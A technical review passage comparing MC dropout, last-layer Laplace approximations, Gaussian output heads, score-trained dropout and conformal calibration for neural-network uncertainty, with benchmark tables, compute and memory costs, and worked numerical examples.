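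| | CRPS, MC dropout | CRPS, score-trained dropout | CRPS, Laplace | NLL, MC dropout | NLL, score-trained dropout | NLL, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material with a hole | 2.06 | 2.65 | 1.85 | 19.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Wings | 0.0045 | 0.0074 | 0.0039 | −3.4 | −3.3 | −3.1 |
| Pipes | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | −5.6 | −5.1 | −4.6 |
| Cars | 2.52 | 3.53 | 2.47 | 17.2 | 5.0 | 33.6 |
| Simplified vehicle bodies | 8.96 | 15.43 | 8.07 | 15.1 | 8.4 | 17.0 |

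The Laplace approximation had the best CRPS of the three methods on four of the five tasks, although its lead on the cars was smaller than the variation between runs. Each method had the best NLL on at least one task. Score-trained dropout, which Bülte and colleagues found to be the best method overall, had the worst CRPS on four tasks, mainly because its mean prediction had the largest error of the three on every task. On the cars, its relative error was 13.8%, compared with 9.0% for MC dropout and 8.6% for Laplace. It still had the best NLL on the two vehicle tasks because its spread was closer to the size of its errors.

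Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues fixed the dropout rate at 0.1 for both dropout methods, while Bülte and colleagues tuned it. Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues also had far fewer training examples than the 10,000 available for Darcy flow, and they applied dropout inside the transformer's attention layers. The two studies don't establish which of these differences was responsible, but the result does show that score training does not always improve accuracy as it did on Darcy flow.

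The treatment of uncertainty was also uneven. The predictive variance of both dropout methods came only from 50 masked runs, without added noise. This omission hurts MC dropout more, because score training already fits the spread to the total error. For the Laplace approximation, Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues chose the prior precision by a grid search on validation data, so it was the only one of the three with a tuned width. To keep computation feasible, they fitted its covariance to at most 50,000 points from the training fields. They did not report coverage, and they calculated the CRPS and NLL as if every predictive distribution were normal, so skew or separate peaks in the dropout samples did not affect these scores.

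They also sorted the test shapes by their distance from the training shapes. From the closest quarter of the cars to the farthest, the Laplace approximation's error rose from 6.6% to 10.8% and its NLL from 20 to 47. MC dropout's error rose from 7.2% to 11.2%, but its NLL rose only from 14.8 to 15.9. The NLL of score-trained dropout rose from 4.4 to 6.0. The Laplace figures varied greatly between runs, but they suggest that a prior precision chosen on validation data did not widen the intervals enough for unusual cars.

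An ensemble of five separately trained networks had the best CRPS on all five tasks, ahead of the study's own proposal, a Gaussian process fitted to a trained network's errors.

### Darcy flow after rescaling

*Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares MC dropout with a last-layer Laplace approximation on Darcy flow, using a Fourier neural operator. It uses 1,000 training examples, 100 test examples and 20 runs with dropout, and multiplies each method's standard deviation by a factor chosen on held-out data. The widths are half-widths in normalised units, so they are not comparable with those of Bülte and colleagues.

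| | Coverage | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 99.0% | 2.34 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 86.9% | 0.77 |
| Deep ensemble | 99.8% | 1.73 |
| Dropout in the first layer only | 99.9% | 2.73 |
| Gaussian noise in the first layer only | 99.7% | 2.03 |

In the study by Bülte and colleagues, Laplace covered 98% of the true values on Darcy flow and MC dropout covered 52%. Song and colleagues found higher coverage for MC dropout than for Laplace, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Song and colleagues rescaled the spreads. A multiplier can give almost any method high coverage, so their figures don't measure how well the original spreads were calibrated.

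These results also do not show which method is better at giving wider bands where errors are larger, because the coverages differ so much. Tripling the Laplace bands would make them about as wide as those of MC dropout and would raise their coverage above 87%, but whether it would reach 99% cannot be determined from the published averages. A fair test would rescale both methods' bands to the same coverage and then compare their widths.

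The ensemble outperformed MC dropout, with higher coverage and narrower bands. So did Gaussian noise in the first layer alone, one of two methods Song and colleagues propose, even though that layer has only 128 of the network's 1.2 million weights. Their other method, dropout in the first layer, gave the highest coverage but also the widest bands. The location and type of randomness can therefore matter as much as the choice between dropout and Laplace.

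### Classification and ordinary regression

The case for the Laplace approximation as a practical method dates largely from 2021, when Daxberger and colleagues argued that people avoided it because they wrongly thought it computationally demanding, hard to implement and inferior. They concluded from their benchmarks that it was competitive with more popular methods, such as variational inference and deep ensembles, while needing little computation. This conclusion covered a family of Laplace methods, including some that treat all the weights as uncertain, not just those in the last layer. They also released the software that Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues later used.

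MC dropout did better in a recent comparison on images. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, used both methods as baselines for a new way of training networks. They averaged 64 samples per prediction and trained each network three times. The networks classified pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10). In the table, "calibration error" is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of correct answers. "Detection" again measures how well the uncertainty separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, here handwritten characters or house numbers.

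| | Accuracy | NLL | Calibration error | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, ordinary network | 89.6% | 0.293 | 0.022 | 76.7% |
| Clothing, MC dropout | 89.7% | 0.281 | 0.013 | 82.1% |
| Clothing, last-layer Laplace | 89.5% | 0.295 | 0.024 | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 90.9% | 0.308 | 0.039 | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10, MC dropout | 92.3% | 0.230 | 0.010 | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace | 90.9% | 0.303 | 0.035 | 85.2% |

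Classification needs no separate noise term, but MC dropout required extra dropout layers, which Singh and colleagues point out may have regularised the network. On CIFAR-10 the dropout network was more accurate to begin with, which explains some of its better NLL. Isolating the effect of sampling would require testing the same network with dropout switched off.

Results on the harder CIFAR-100 images suggest that dropout can have only a modest effect. The dropout network and the ordinary one were both 64.9% accurate, and dropout lowered the NLL only from 1.334 to 1.298. Singh and colleagues did not test Laplace on this dataset.

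The Laplace rows are nearly the same as the ordinary network's. A high prior precision would have this effect. In the study by Eschenhagen and colleagues, the last-layer approximation changed confidence on unfamiliar images much more, so the small effect here may come from the settings rather than the method. Singh and colleagues tuned settings extensively only on the clothing images and used settings from earlier work for the larger datasets.

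Better calibration did not come with better detection on CIFAR-10. MC dropout had by far the lowest calibration error of the three but was the worst at detecting house numbers, while the ordinary network was the best. The differences in detection are within about one standard deviation between runs, too small to rank the three, but neither method showed an advantage over the ordinary network.

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, found a similar split on artificial data with two classes. They compared MC dropout with five other methods, including an ensemble and a Gaussian process, but not with Laplace. All six were reasonably well calibrated on test data similar to the training data. None of the neural network methods gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of evidence further from the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues used only three datasets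 and warn against generalising from them.

For ordinary regression, the main tests, such as those by Gal and Ghahramani and by Jordahn and colleagues, have compared each method with its own alternatives. Rodemann and colleagues compared the classical Laplace approximation with a variant that adds the model's own prediction to the data as if it were an observation. The variant then measures how the likelihood, the prior and the curvature change. Its predictions were better calibrated on a range of simulated and real datasets. These studies used different data, noise models and tuning, so their scores cannot be combined to rank Gaussian heads, dropout and Laplace.

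## Computing time and memory

Producing a predictive distribution can take extra computing time or memory during training, prediction, or both, and the Laplace approximation adds a fitting step between training and prediction. The table gives the number of passes (runs of the whole network). T is the number of dropout samples per prediction, and M is the number of samples per training example in score training.

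| | Training, per example | After training | Prediction, per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian head | 1 pass | Nothing | 1 pass |
| MC dropout | 1 pass | Nothing | T passes |
| Score-trained dropout | M passes | Nothing | T passes |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 pass | 1 pass per training example, then a matrix inversion | 1 pass and a small matrix product |

A training pass takes longer than a prediction pass because it also computes gradients. The extra layer of a Gaussian head is usually small. With 512 hidden units before the output, it adds 513 weights per output value.

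Tuning requires computation that the table doesn't include. Changing the dropout rate normally means retraining the network, whereas the prior precision of the Laplace approximation can be changed by repeating only the calculations that follow training. Weber and colleagues note that tuning by the marginal likelihood takes even less computation, because it needs neither matrix inversions nor new predictions.

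Published timings often cover only some of these stages. The runtimes in *Ribbon* (2026), which proposes a fast imitation of retraining on reweighted data, exclude training the base network and searching for settings by hand. For MC dropout they cover only the repeated passes, and for Laplace they include building the curvature matrix. On a network with ten hidden units, MC dropout took 0.43 seconds and a deep ensemble took 2.13 seconds, but the ensemble's figure includes training its additional members. This comparison applies to someone who already has a network trained with dropout, and anyone else has to add the time for a training run.

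### Repeated passes at prediction time

Dropout passes do not depend on one another, and Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, call them "trivially parallelizable". A graphics processor (GPU) can process T copies of an input as one batch and give each copy its own mask. If the GPU has spare capacity, this may take hardly any longer than a single pass, although it still requires T times as much computation.

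When memory is limited, the passes can run one after another. The mean and variance can then be computed from running totals, but exact quantiles require storing all the samples. A hundred samples of a forecast with 87 million values, like those of the weather model FGN, take up about 35 gigabytes in single precision (four bytes per number).

Houben and colleagues estimate that MC dropout multiplies the cost of prediction by 20 to 100, and that using dropout only in the last layer reduces this factor to between 2 and 10. The saving arises because the layers before the first mask return the same values every time and so need to run only once. If a share s of the computation comes after the first mask, T samples cost the equivalent of

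(1 − s) + Ts passes.

If the earlier layers run only once and the last layer accounts for 1% of the computation in a forward pass, drawing 50 samples takes about as much computation as 1.5 passes instead of 50. The estimate of 2 to 10 passes is therefore too high for a large network with a small last layer.

In regression, last-layer dropout does not even need samples for the mean and variance. With trained weights wᵢ, hidden units aᵢ and dropout rate p, the variance is exactly

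p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²aᵢ².

Last-layer dropout, like the last-layer Laplace approximation, treats the earlier layers as known. Gillis and Trappenberg give this as the reason last-layer dropout recovers only part of the benefit of full dropout. The Laplace approximation at least accounts for the number of observations and the correlations between weights, and it needs about as little computation per prediction, so low computation alone is a weak reason to choose last-layer dropout.

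### Storing the last-layer covariance

For the Laplace approximation, memory can be a bigger problem than time. A classifier with 512 features and 1,000 classes has 512,000 last-layer weights, excluding biases. These weights take up 2 megabytes in single precision, but their covariance matrix has about 2.6 × 10¹¹ entries and takes up roughly a terabyte.

| Form of the covariance | Numbers to store | Memory |
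|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 1 terabyte |
| Kronecker | 1.3 million | 5 megabytes |
| Diagonal | 512,000 | 2 megabytes |

The diagonal form keeps the curvature for each weight and discards the terms linking different weights. Suppose two hidden units both return 1 on all 9 training examples, in a regression with a noise variance and prior precision of 1. The data then constrain the sum of the two weights well but do not constrain their difference. With the full curvature matrix, the variance from the weights is 0.11 for a new input that also sets both units to 1, and 0.53 for one that sets one unit to 1 and the other to 0. The diagonal form gives 0.20 and 0.10, so the familiar input wrongly gets the larger variance.

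The Kronecker form keeps many of these links. For a single training example, the curvature is a product of two smaller matrices. One is φφᵀ, which has 512 rows and columns and contains the products of the features. The other, G, has 1,000 rows and columns and contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Each entry of the large matrix is an entry of φφᵀ times an entry of G. The full form adds up these large matrices over all the training examples. The Kronecker form averages the two small matrices separately and multiplies the averages, so it stores only

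512² + 1,000² = 1,262,144 numbers.

Inverting the matrix also becomes easy, because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the product of the two inverses.

Separate averages lose the connection between an example's features and the curvature of its loss. Take a classifier with one feature, one logit and two training examples. The first has a feature of 1 and a predicted probability of 0.5, and the second has a feature of 3 and a probability of 0.99. The exact curvature, before adding the prior precision, is

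0.25 × 1 + 0.0099 × 9 = 0.34.

The Kronecker form gives 2 × 0.13 × 5 = 1.30, nearly four times as much, so the variance is nearly four times too small. This error can arise whenever the network makes confident predictions on inputs with large features.

Adding the prior precision λ can introduce a further error. Daxberger and colleagues describe a common shortcut that adds √λ to the diagonal of each small matrix before multiplying them. If the matrices are the numbers 4 and 1, and λ is 1, the shortcut gives 5 × 2 = 10 instead of 4 × 1 + 1 = 5. Computing the eigenvalues of the two matrices avoids this error, because one can then add λ to each product of eigenvalues.

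In regression with squared error and the same noise variance for every output, G is the same for all examples, so the Kronecker form is exact. All 1,000 outputs can share one 512 × 512 matrix, which takes up about a megabyte, compared with the terabyte needed for classification in this example.

Even in classification, the full covariance matrix is practical when the last layer is small. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) used the full matrix for two networks that classify sleep recordings. One of them ends in a convolution that applies the same weights to every time window, so the matrix does not grow with the length of the recording. Similarly, the matrix does not grow with the number of grid points in neural operators that apply the same last layer at every point.

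Daxberger and colleagues measured the memory used by a network that sorts photographs into ten classes. It took 11 megabytes alone and 12 with a Kronecker last-layer approximation, while an ensemble of five took 55. They also compared the three forms on pictures of clothing, drawing 100 samples per prediction. For that comparison they tuned the prior during training, unlike in the last-layer method they recommend for trained networks.

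| | NLL | Detection of unfamiliar images | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0.302 | 83.2% | 29.5 s |
| Kronecker | 0.282 | 83.6% | 30.6 s |
| Full | 0.285 | 87.6% | 62.8 s |

The Kronecker form matched the full one on familiar images at half the prediction time, but it was clearly worse at detecting unfamiliar ones.

A low-rank form, another compromise, stores only the directions in which the curvature is largest and uses the prior precision for the rest. The software by Weber and colleagues finds these directions by multiplying the curvature matrix by vectors, without storing the matrix. On their noisy sine wave, with all the weights uncertain and the settings tuned for the lowest NLL, the low-rank form scored 0.50, the full form 0.51 and the diagonal form 2.58. When they tuned only the prior precision, using the marginal likelihood, the diagonal form did better than the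 full form, scoring 0.77 against 0.85.

### Predicting with the Laplace approximation

Daxberger and colleagues found that classification with the probit formula took essentially as long as with the ordinary network. Sampling took only about 20% longer, because they drew the samples from the Gaussian over the logits without running the network again. They could therefore use 10,000 samples per prediction in their tests on real-world data. They described Laplace as the least computationally demanding of the methods they compared, which did not include MC dropout.

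*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, used typical settings for both methods, with 50 passes for dropout and 50 sets of last-layer weights drawn from a diagonal Laplace approximation. To save fitting time, it estimated the curvature from 200 batches of training data. When the curvature is summed over only part of the data, the sum must be scaled up to the whole dataset, or the variance will be too large.

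Treating all the weights as uncertain requires computing the gradient of the output with respect to every weight for each new input. Wilson and colleagues found that restricting the method to the last layer of their film-review classifier made inference and sampling ten times faster on an H100 GPU and reduced peak memory by a factor of 3.5.

### Training on several samples

Bülte and colleagues timed training on the shallow-water equations with an RTX A6000 GPU, using three samples per example for the score-trained methods. Training stopped after ten epochs (full passes through the training data) without an improvement in validation loss. The last column is the product of the two before it.

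| | Seconds per epoch | Average number of epochs | Seconds per training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 22.4 | 113 | 2,520 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 21.6 | 140 | 3,020 |
| Score-trained dropout | 58.7 | 132 | 7,770 |
| Score-trained Gaussian head | 31.9 | 210 | 6,700 |

The Laplace row covers ordinary training but not fitting the covariance. An epoch took just over half as long with the Gaussian head as with score-trained dropout, but the Gaussian head needed many more epochs, so its total training time was only about 14% shorter. Both methods took more than twice as long to train as MC dropout.

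The Gaussian head also needed more memory, so Bülte and colleagues reduced its batch size from 32 to 16. This doubled the number of weight updates per epoch, which is probably part of the reason its epochs took longer. The memory problem may be specific to their software, because score-trained dropout normally has to store the hidden activations of all three passes until it has computed the gradients, whereas the head stores those of only one.

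On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, they varied the number of training samples from 3 to 50.

| Samples per example | Dropout, seconds per epoch | Dropout, seconds per run | Gaussian head, seconds per epoch | Gaussian head, seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.7 | 5,700 | 31.1 | 5,070 |
| 5 | 44.6 | 6,870 | 29.8 | 4,340 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 7,550 | 31.4 | 4,770 |
| 20 | 90.6 | 12,240 | 35.1 | 4,730 |
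| 50 | 181.5 | 17,780 | 43.4 | 7,860 |

With dropout, an epoch took about 28 seconds plus 3 seconds per sample. Three samples account for only about 9 of the 37 seconds, so score training added much less per epoch here than on the shallow-water equations.

In measurements by Bülte and colleagues, going from 3 to 50 samples added 12 seconds per epoch for the Gaussian head and 144 seconds for dropout. Both methods compare every pair of samples to compute the energy score, but dropout also needs a separate pass through the network for each sample. These extra passes must account for nearly all of the difference, which suggests that they are dropout's main bottleneck, although Bülte and colleagues name the energy score.

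Dropout's NLL improved only irregularly with more samples. It was 3.0 with 3 samples, 2.3 with 10, 5.3 with 20 and 1.9 with 50. Ten samples looks like a reasonable compromise, since training takes about a third longer than with three. Bülte and colleagues also suggest starting with few samples and adding more as training proceeds, but did not test this.

Several GPUs can share the samples. In *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026) gave every GPU the same training examples but different random samples, then averaged the gradients. With p GPUs, this reduces the memory needed on each by a factor of up to p. When they increased the number of samples in proportion to the number of GPUs, the training time stayed nearly constant. For a fixed amount of work, the usual method of splitting the examples between GPUs was faster. Their method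 is designed for losses that average over samples. For the energy score, the GPUs would also have to exchange their outputs, because the loss depends on the distances between the outputs.

An epoch with a Gaussian head should take about as long as one with an ordinary network if the loss is the NLL or the closed-form CRPS, because neither needs samples.

### Starting from a trained network

Dropout adds no weights, so score training can continue from an existing network. Bülte and colleagues tried this on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Fine-tuning took about 2,400 seconds and 46 epochs, compared with 7,040 seconds and 151 epochs for training from scratch. The fine-tuned network had slightly better CRPS and coverage but worse NLL.

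Training the original network took 4,690 seconds, so both stages together took as long as score training from scratch. Fine-tuning saves time only if the trained network already exists. The starting network was probably trained with dropout, since its scores are identical to those of the MC dropout network, although Bülte and colleagues call it deterministic. A network trained without dropout might need longer fine-tuning.

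The method that took 7,040 seconds took about 5,700 seconds with three samples in the study of sample numbers, so these timings are not very precise. Given this variation, the Gaussian head's 14% shorter time on the shallow-water equations is too small a difference to decide between the two methods. Its advantage is much clearer at prediction time, when it needs one pass instead of 100 to draw 100 samples.

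### When repeated passes become expensive

Dropout's repeated passes matter more when the network will make many predictions. In Song and colleagues' Darcy flow comparison, run on a single RTX 4090 GPU, training took about ten minutes each for MC dropout and Laplace, and more than 100 minutes for the ensemble. Fitting the Laplace curvature took one more minute. Making 20 MC dropout passes for each of the 100 test cases took about a minute in total, or half a minute with dropout in the first layer alone. On their larger car-flow task, training took about six hours and the dropout predictions for 100 cars took seven minutes.

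At these speeds, a dropout pass takes about 0.03 seconds. If passes take equally long for the other methods, Laplace makes up for its minute of fitting after about 100 predictions, because each prediction needs 19 fewer passes than dropout with 20 samples. An ensemble of ten networks needs 10 fewer passes per prediction, so it makes up for its extra hour and a half of training after about 18,000 predictions.

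In the same study, raising the number of MC dropout passes from 1,000 to 10,000 made practically no difference to the mean or the uncertainty bands. With only about five passes, the outputs could be almost identical, making the spread too small.

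## Combining the methods and recalibrating their intervals

A Gaussian output head mainly captures data noise, while MC dropout and the last-layer Laplace approximation capture model uncertainty, so one network can combine a Gaussian head with either method. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) combines a head with dropout to estimate depth from photographs. Its network outputs a mean and the logarithm of a variance for every pixel. Training minimizes the Gaussian NLL with dropout switched on. At prediction time, each run uses a new dropout mask and produces its own mean and variance.

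Kendall and Gal argue that data noise is more useful to model than model uncertainty when there is a lot of data, because the data remove most of the model uncertainty. But the noise variance alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data, so they also kept dropout.

### Adding the variances

If W stands for the random weights, the law of total variance is

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, W)] + Var(E[y | x, W]).

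The first term is the average data noise and the second is the model uncertainty. With T dropout runs that return means μₜ and variances σₜ², the estimate is

(1/T) Σ σₜ² + (1/T) Σ (μₜ − μ̄)².

Suppose three runs forecast tomorrow's temperature.

| Run | Mean (°C) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 1 |

The variances average 2. The means average 12 and have a variance of (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. The total variance is 4.67, which gives a standard deviation of 2.2 °C, compared with 1.4 °C from the noise alone and 1.6 °C from the dropout spread alone. With three runs, dividing by the number of runs, T, underestimates the variance of the means by a third on average. Dividing by T − 1 corrects this and gives 4 instead of 2.67. With 50 runs, the difference is 2%.

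To draw a sample, one picks a run at random and draws from its normal distribution. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the variance formula is exact for this mixture of normal distributions. But the mixture need not be normal itself, so a normal distribution with the same variance may give the wrong intervals. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) combines the two variances in this way.

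The Laplace approximation needs no repeated runs, because its term φ(x)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x) can be added to the head's variance. In the one-weight example with 9 observations, the head alone gives a variance of about 0.89 at both x = 1 and x = 10. With 0.89 as the noise variance, the Laplace term adds 0.09 at x = 1 and 9.0 at x = 10. The totals, 0.98 and 9.9, are close to the exact values of 1.1 and 11.

### When the split can be trusted

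The two terms separate noise from model uncertainty only if the network's mean can fit the true function and training has reached that fit. Suppose the data follow y = x² exactly, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model is a straight line with a constant variance. The best line is flat at 1/3, and the learned variance is 0.089. More data shrink the Laplace term towards zero but leave the learned variance at 0.089, which appears in the formula as data noise even though a curved model would remove it. As Detlefsen and colleagues note, when one network models the mean and another the variance, the variance network has to cover both kinds of uncertainty.

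A variance fitted to held-out errors also includes both the noise and the error of the mean, so adding the Laplace term counts the error of the mean twice. In the one-weight example with 9 observations, this raises the variance at x = 1 from 1.11 to 1.22, about 10% too high.

If a network learns its variance with dropout switched on, the total predictive variance can count the spread of the runs twice. In the one-weight example with a dropout rate of 0.1 and many observations, the average prediction is 1.8 and the variance of the runs is 0.36. A constant learned variance matches the average squared error of individual runs, which is 1 from the noise, 0.04 from the bias and 0.36 from the masks, or 1.40 in total. Adding the variance of the runs at prediction time gives 1.76, although the average prediction has a squared error of only 1.04. *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019)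 requires model uncertainty on the training data to be small relative to the noise when the two variances are added only at prediction time.

If training scores only the whole predictive distribution, the data cannot determine how much of the variance comes from noise and how much from uncertain weights. A normal forecast with a variance of 5 might have 5 from noise, or 1 from noise and 4 from uncertain weights. Every scoring rule gives these the same score because they are the same distribution. Greenbury and colleagues therefore treat the spread of their score-trained networks as overall uncertainty and do not divide it. The total is also easier to trust than the split, because held-out observations can test the total directly.

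### Learning the last layer's distribution during training

A variational Bayesian last layer learns the distribution of the final weights along with the rest of the network, instead of fitting it afterwards. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, give these weights a normal distribution with mean w̄ and covariance S. For one output, the loss per training example is

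½ log σ² + (y − w̄·φ)²/(2σ²) + φᵀSφ/(2σ²) + KL/N,

apart from constants and weight decay on the hidden layers. Here N is the number of training examples and KL measures how far the distribution of the weights is from the prior. The first two terms are the ordinary Gaussian NLL. The third pushes S towards zero, and the KL term stops it from getting there. Averaging a loss over random weights usually requires samples, but here the average squared error is exactly (y − w̄·φ)² + φᵀSφ, so no sampling is necessary.

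In the one-weight example with 9 observations and a noise variance of 1, the variational loss is smallest at w̄ = 1.8 and S = 0.1, which is the exact posterior. The variational last layer and the Laplace approximation therefore agree in regression with fixed features and noise. They differ when the hidden layers are still being trained, because the variational loss also changes the features. The variational last layer uses the same prediction formula as Laplace and needs one pass, plus extra computation that grows as the square of the last layer's width.

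In joint training, flexible features can make the fitted distribution too narrow. Harrison and colleagues did not see this in practice, which they attribute to the randomness of training on small batches. For existing networks, they describe a version that freezes the features and trains only the last layer's distribution and the noise. For classification, they use a less exact bound, which the problem requires, and ignore covariances between the weights of different classes. They report better accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs than their baselines.

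*Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training* (2024) uses variational last layers to search for the best input with few expensive trials. Such searches depend on good uncertainty estimates where data are scarce, and *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) criticises variational last layers on this point. Like last-layer Laplace, these layers treat the features as known and can only give Gaussian outputs.

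### Split conformal prediction

Whichever method produces the standard deviations, they may be too small or too large. Split conformal prediction corrects the intervals using n calibration cases that the model has not seen:

1. For each calibration case, compute |y − μ|/σ, the error in units of the predicted standard deviation.
2. Sort these scores. For intervals at level 1 − α, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
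3. For a new input, use the interval from μ − qσ to μ + qσ.

With 99 calibration cases and a level of 90%, q is the 90th smallest score. For a correct normal forecast, q would be about 1.64. If q is 3.3, the intervals need to be twice as wide.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score with probability at least 90%. If there are no ties, the coverage exceeds the stated level by at most 1/(n + 1). The guarantee holds even if the errors are not normal or the model is poor.

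Gillis and Trappenberg stress that exchangeability fails when new inputs come from a different distribution, and that the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. If a tenth of the cases are difficult, 90% intervals could miss the outcome in every difficult case and still meet the guarantee by containing it in all the others.

### Weighted Laplace and calibration together in CLAPS

*CLAPS* combines a Gaussian head, a last-layer Laplace approximation and conformal calibration. The method first trains the head on the NLL and then freezes the network, with features φ(x) and learned noise variance h²(x). Next it computes the last-layer covariance as

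Σ = (λI + Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ/h²(xᵢ))⁻¹,

where the sum runs over the training examples, so noisy examples count for less. In the one-weight example, 9 observations with a noise variance of 1 leave the weight with a variance of 0.10, while 9 with a noise variance of 4 leave it with 0.31. The predictive variance is h²(x) + φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x), and conformal calibration then sets the width of the intervals. The Laplace step adds little computation. With 64 features, computing the covariance took about 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for training.

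The main experiment used eight regression datasets, including house prices, bicycle hire and the strength of concrete, with 20 random splits of each. The table shows results for 90% intervals. Widths and interval scores are relative to a baseline that used the same trained networks as CLAPS but scaled its intervals by the learned noise alone.

| Scale of the intervals | Coverage | Average width | Interval score (lower is better) |
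|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90.2% | +16.8% | +25.5% |
| Learned noise | 90.0% | – | – |
| Learned noise and weighted Laplace (CLAPS) | 89.8% | −1.3% | −1.1% |

Nearly all the gain over constant-width intervals came from the learned noise. The Laplace term helped slightly more on the 20% of test cases least similar to the training data, where it lowered the interval score by 1.8%.

Weighting by the noise did not always help. On artificial data with dense and sparse regions at two noise levels, an unweighted Laplace term gave an interval score of 3.60, compared with 3.64 for CLAPS and 3.67 for the learned noise alone. In another artificial test, a procedure that also trained its networks on most of the calibration data scored 1.90, far better than CLAPS at 2.64. The calibration data contained many more examples from the sparse region, so training on them helped much more in this test than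 better estimating where data were missing.

A further experiment shows how the intervals fail when exchangeability does not hold. The trained networks and calibration stayed fixed while the test inputs changed. Some unfamiliar inputs produced unfamiliar features in the last hidden layer, while others produced features close to those of the training data.

| Test inputs | Coverage, learned noise | Coverage, CLAPS | Width, learned noise | Width, CLAPS |
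|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 90% | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| Unfamiliar, with unfamiliar features | 19% | 39% | 1.90 | 4.40 |
| Unfamiliar, with familiar features | 41% | 43% | 1.89 | 1.97 |

The Laplace term more than doubled the width of the intervals when the features were unfamiliar, but coverage was still far below 90%. The term made almost no difference when the features looked familiar. Model uncertainty makes intervals respond to some kinds of unfamiliar input, but it does not replace the lost coverage guarantee.

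### Calibrating forecasts of physical systems

Greenbury and colleagues tested conformal calibration on 100-step forecasts of their four simulated systems. One kind of model was an ensemble driven by Gaussian noise in the hidden units and trained on the CRPS. The other used flow matching, which turned random noise into a forecast in 50 small steps. They simulated about 100 new trajectories per system for calibration and computed a separate q for every grid point, variable and time step.

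Before calibration, 90% intervals covered 43% to 87% of the true values for the noise-driven ensembles, depending on the system, and 34% to 65% for flow matching. After calibration, both covered 90% to 92% on three systems but too much on the chemical reaction, at 99% and 98%. The intervals often had to become much wider.

| System | Median widening, noise-driven ensemble | Median widening, flow matching |
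|---|---|---|
| Advection–diffusion | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |
| Smoke | 2.9 times | 6.7 times |
| Quantum fluid | 3.4 times | 5.9 times |
| Chemical reaction | 18 times | 8.4 times |

Calibrating each time step separately mattered because the original intervals became less reliable later in the forecast. For smoke, the noise-driven ensemble's coverage was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 53 points too low at the last. After calibration, coverage was within 6 points of 90% at every step for all systems except the chemical reaction.

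The excess coverage on the chemical reaction was probably due to chance. The test set had only 24 trajectories and happened to contain none of the rare ones that the models predict very badly. On 48 other new trajectories, the same calibration gave coverage of 92% and 89%. Although the noise-driven ensemble's average coverage was correct there, its coverage varied widely between patterns, from 69% for maze-like ones to 100% for small moving spots called gliders.

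Small calibration sets mostly affected the width of the intervals. With 9 to 100 trajectories, average coverage stayed between 87% and 96%. With fewer than 20, q was the largest score in the set. The interval score was then up to twice as high as with 100 trajectories on three systems, and 8 to 24 times as high on the chemical reaction. Fifty trajectories were nearly as good as 100, except on the chemical reaction.

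### Poor ranking and wrong correlations

Multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor does not change which cases have the widest intervals. Suppose four cases have errors of 1, 1, 3 and 3, and we choose a single factor that makes the intervals just wide enough to contain all four outcomes.

| Predicted standard deviations | Factor | Half-widths afterwards | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
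| 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 6 | 9, 9, 3, 3 | 6 |

All three forecasts end up with full coverage, but the one that ranked the cases wrongly needs intervals three times as wide on average. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (Haq, 2026) therefore measures ranking and scale separately. It measures ranking by the rank correlation between predicted variances and squared errors, and scale by fitting a straight line to the squared errors against the predicted variances. The line should have a slope of 1 and pass through zero. The paper's networks draw their weights from a distribution that depends on the input. On a sine wave, they ranked cases outside the training range almost perfectly, but their errors grew much faster than their variances. Rescaling can correct this kind of mismatch if calibration data from outside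 the training range are available.

Calibrating each grid point separately, as Greenbury and colleagues did, can also correct a spread that is always too small in one part of the field, but not a spread that is too small on difficult days and too large on easy ones at the same point.

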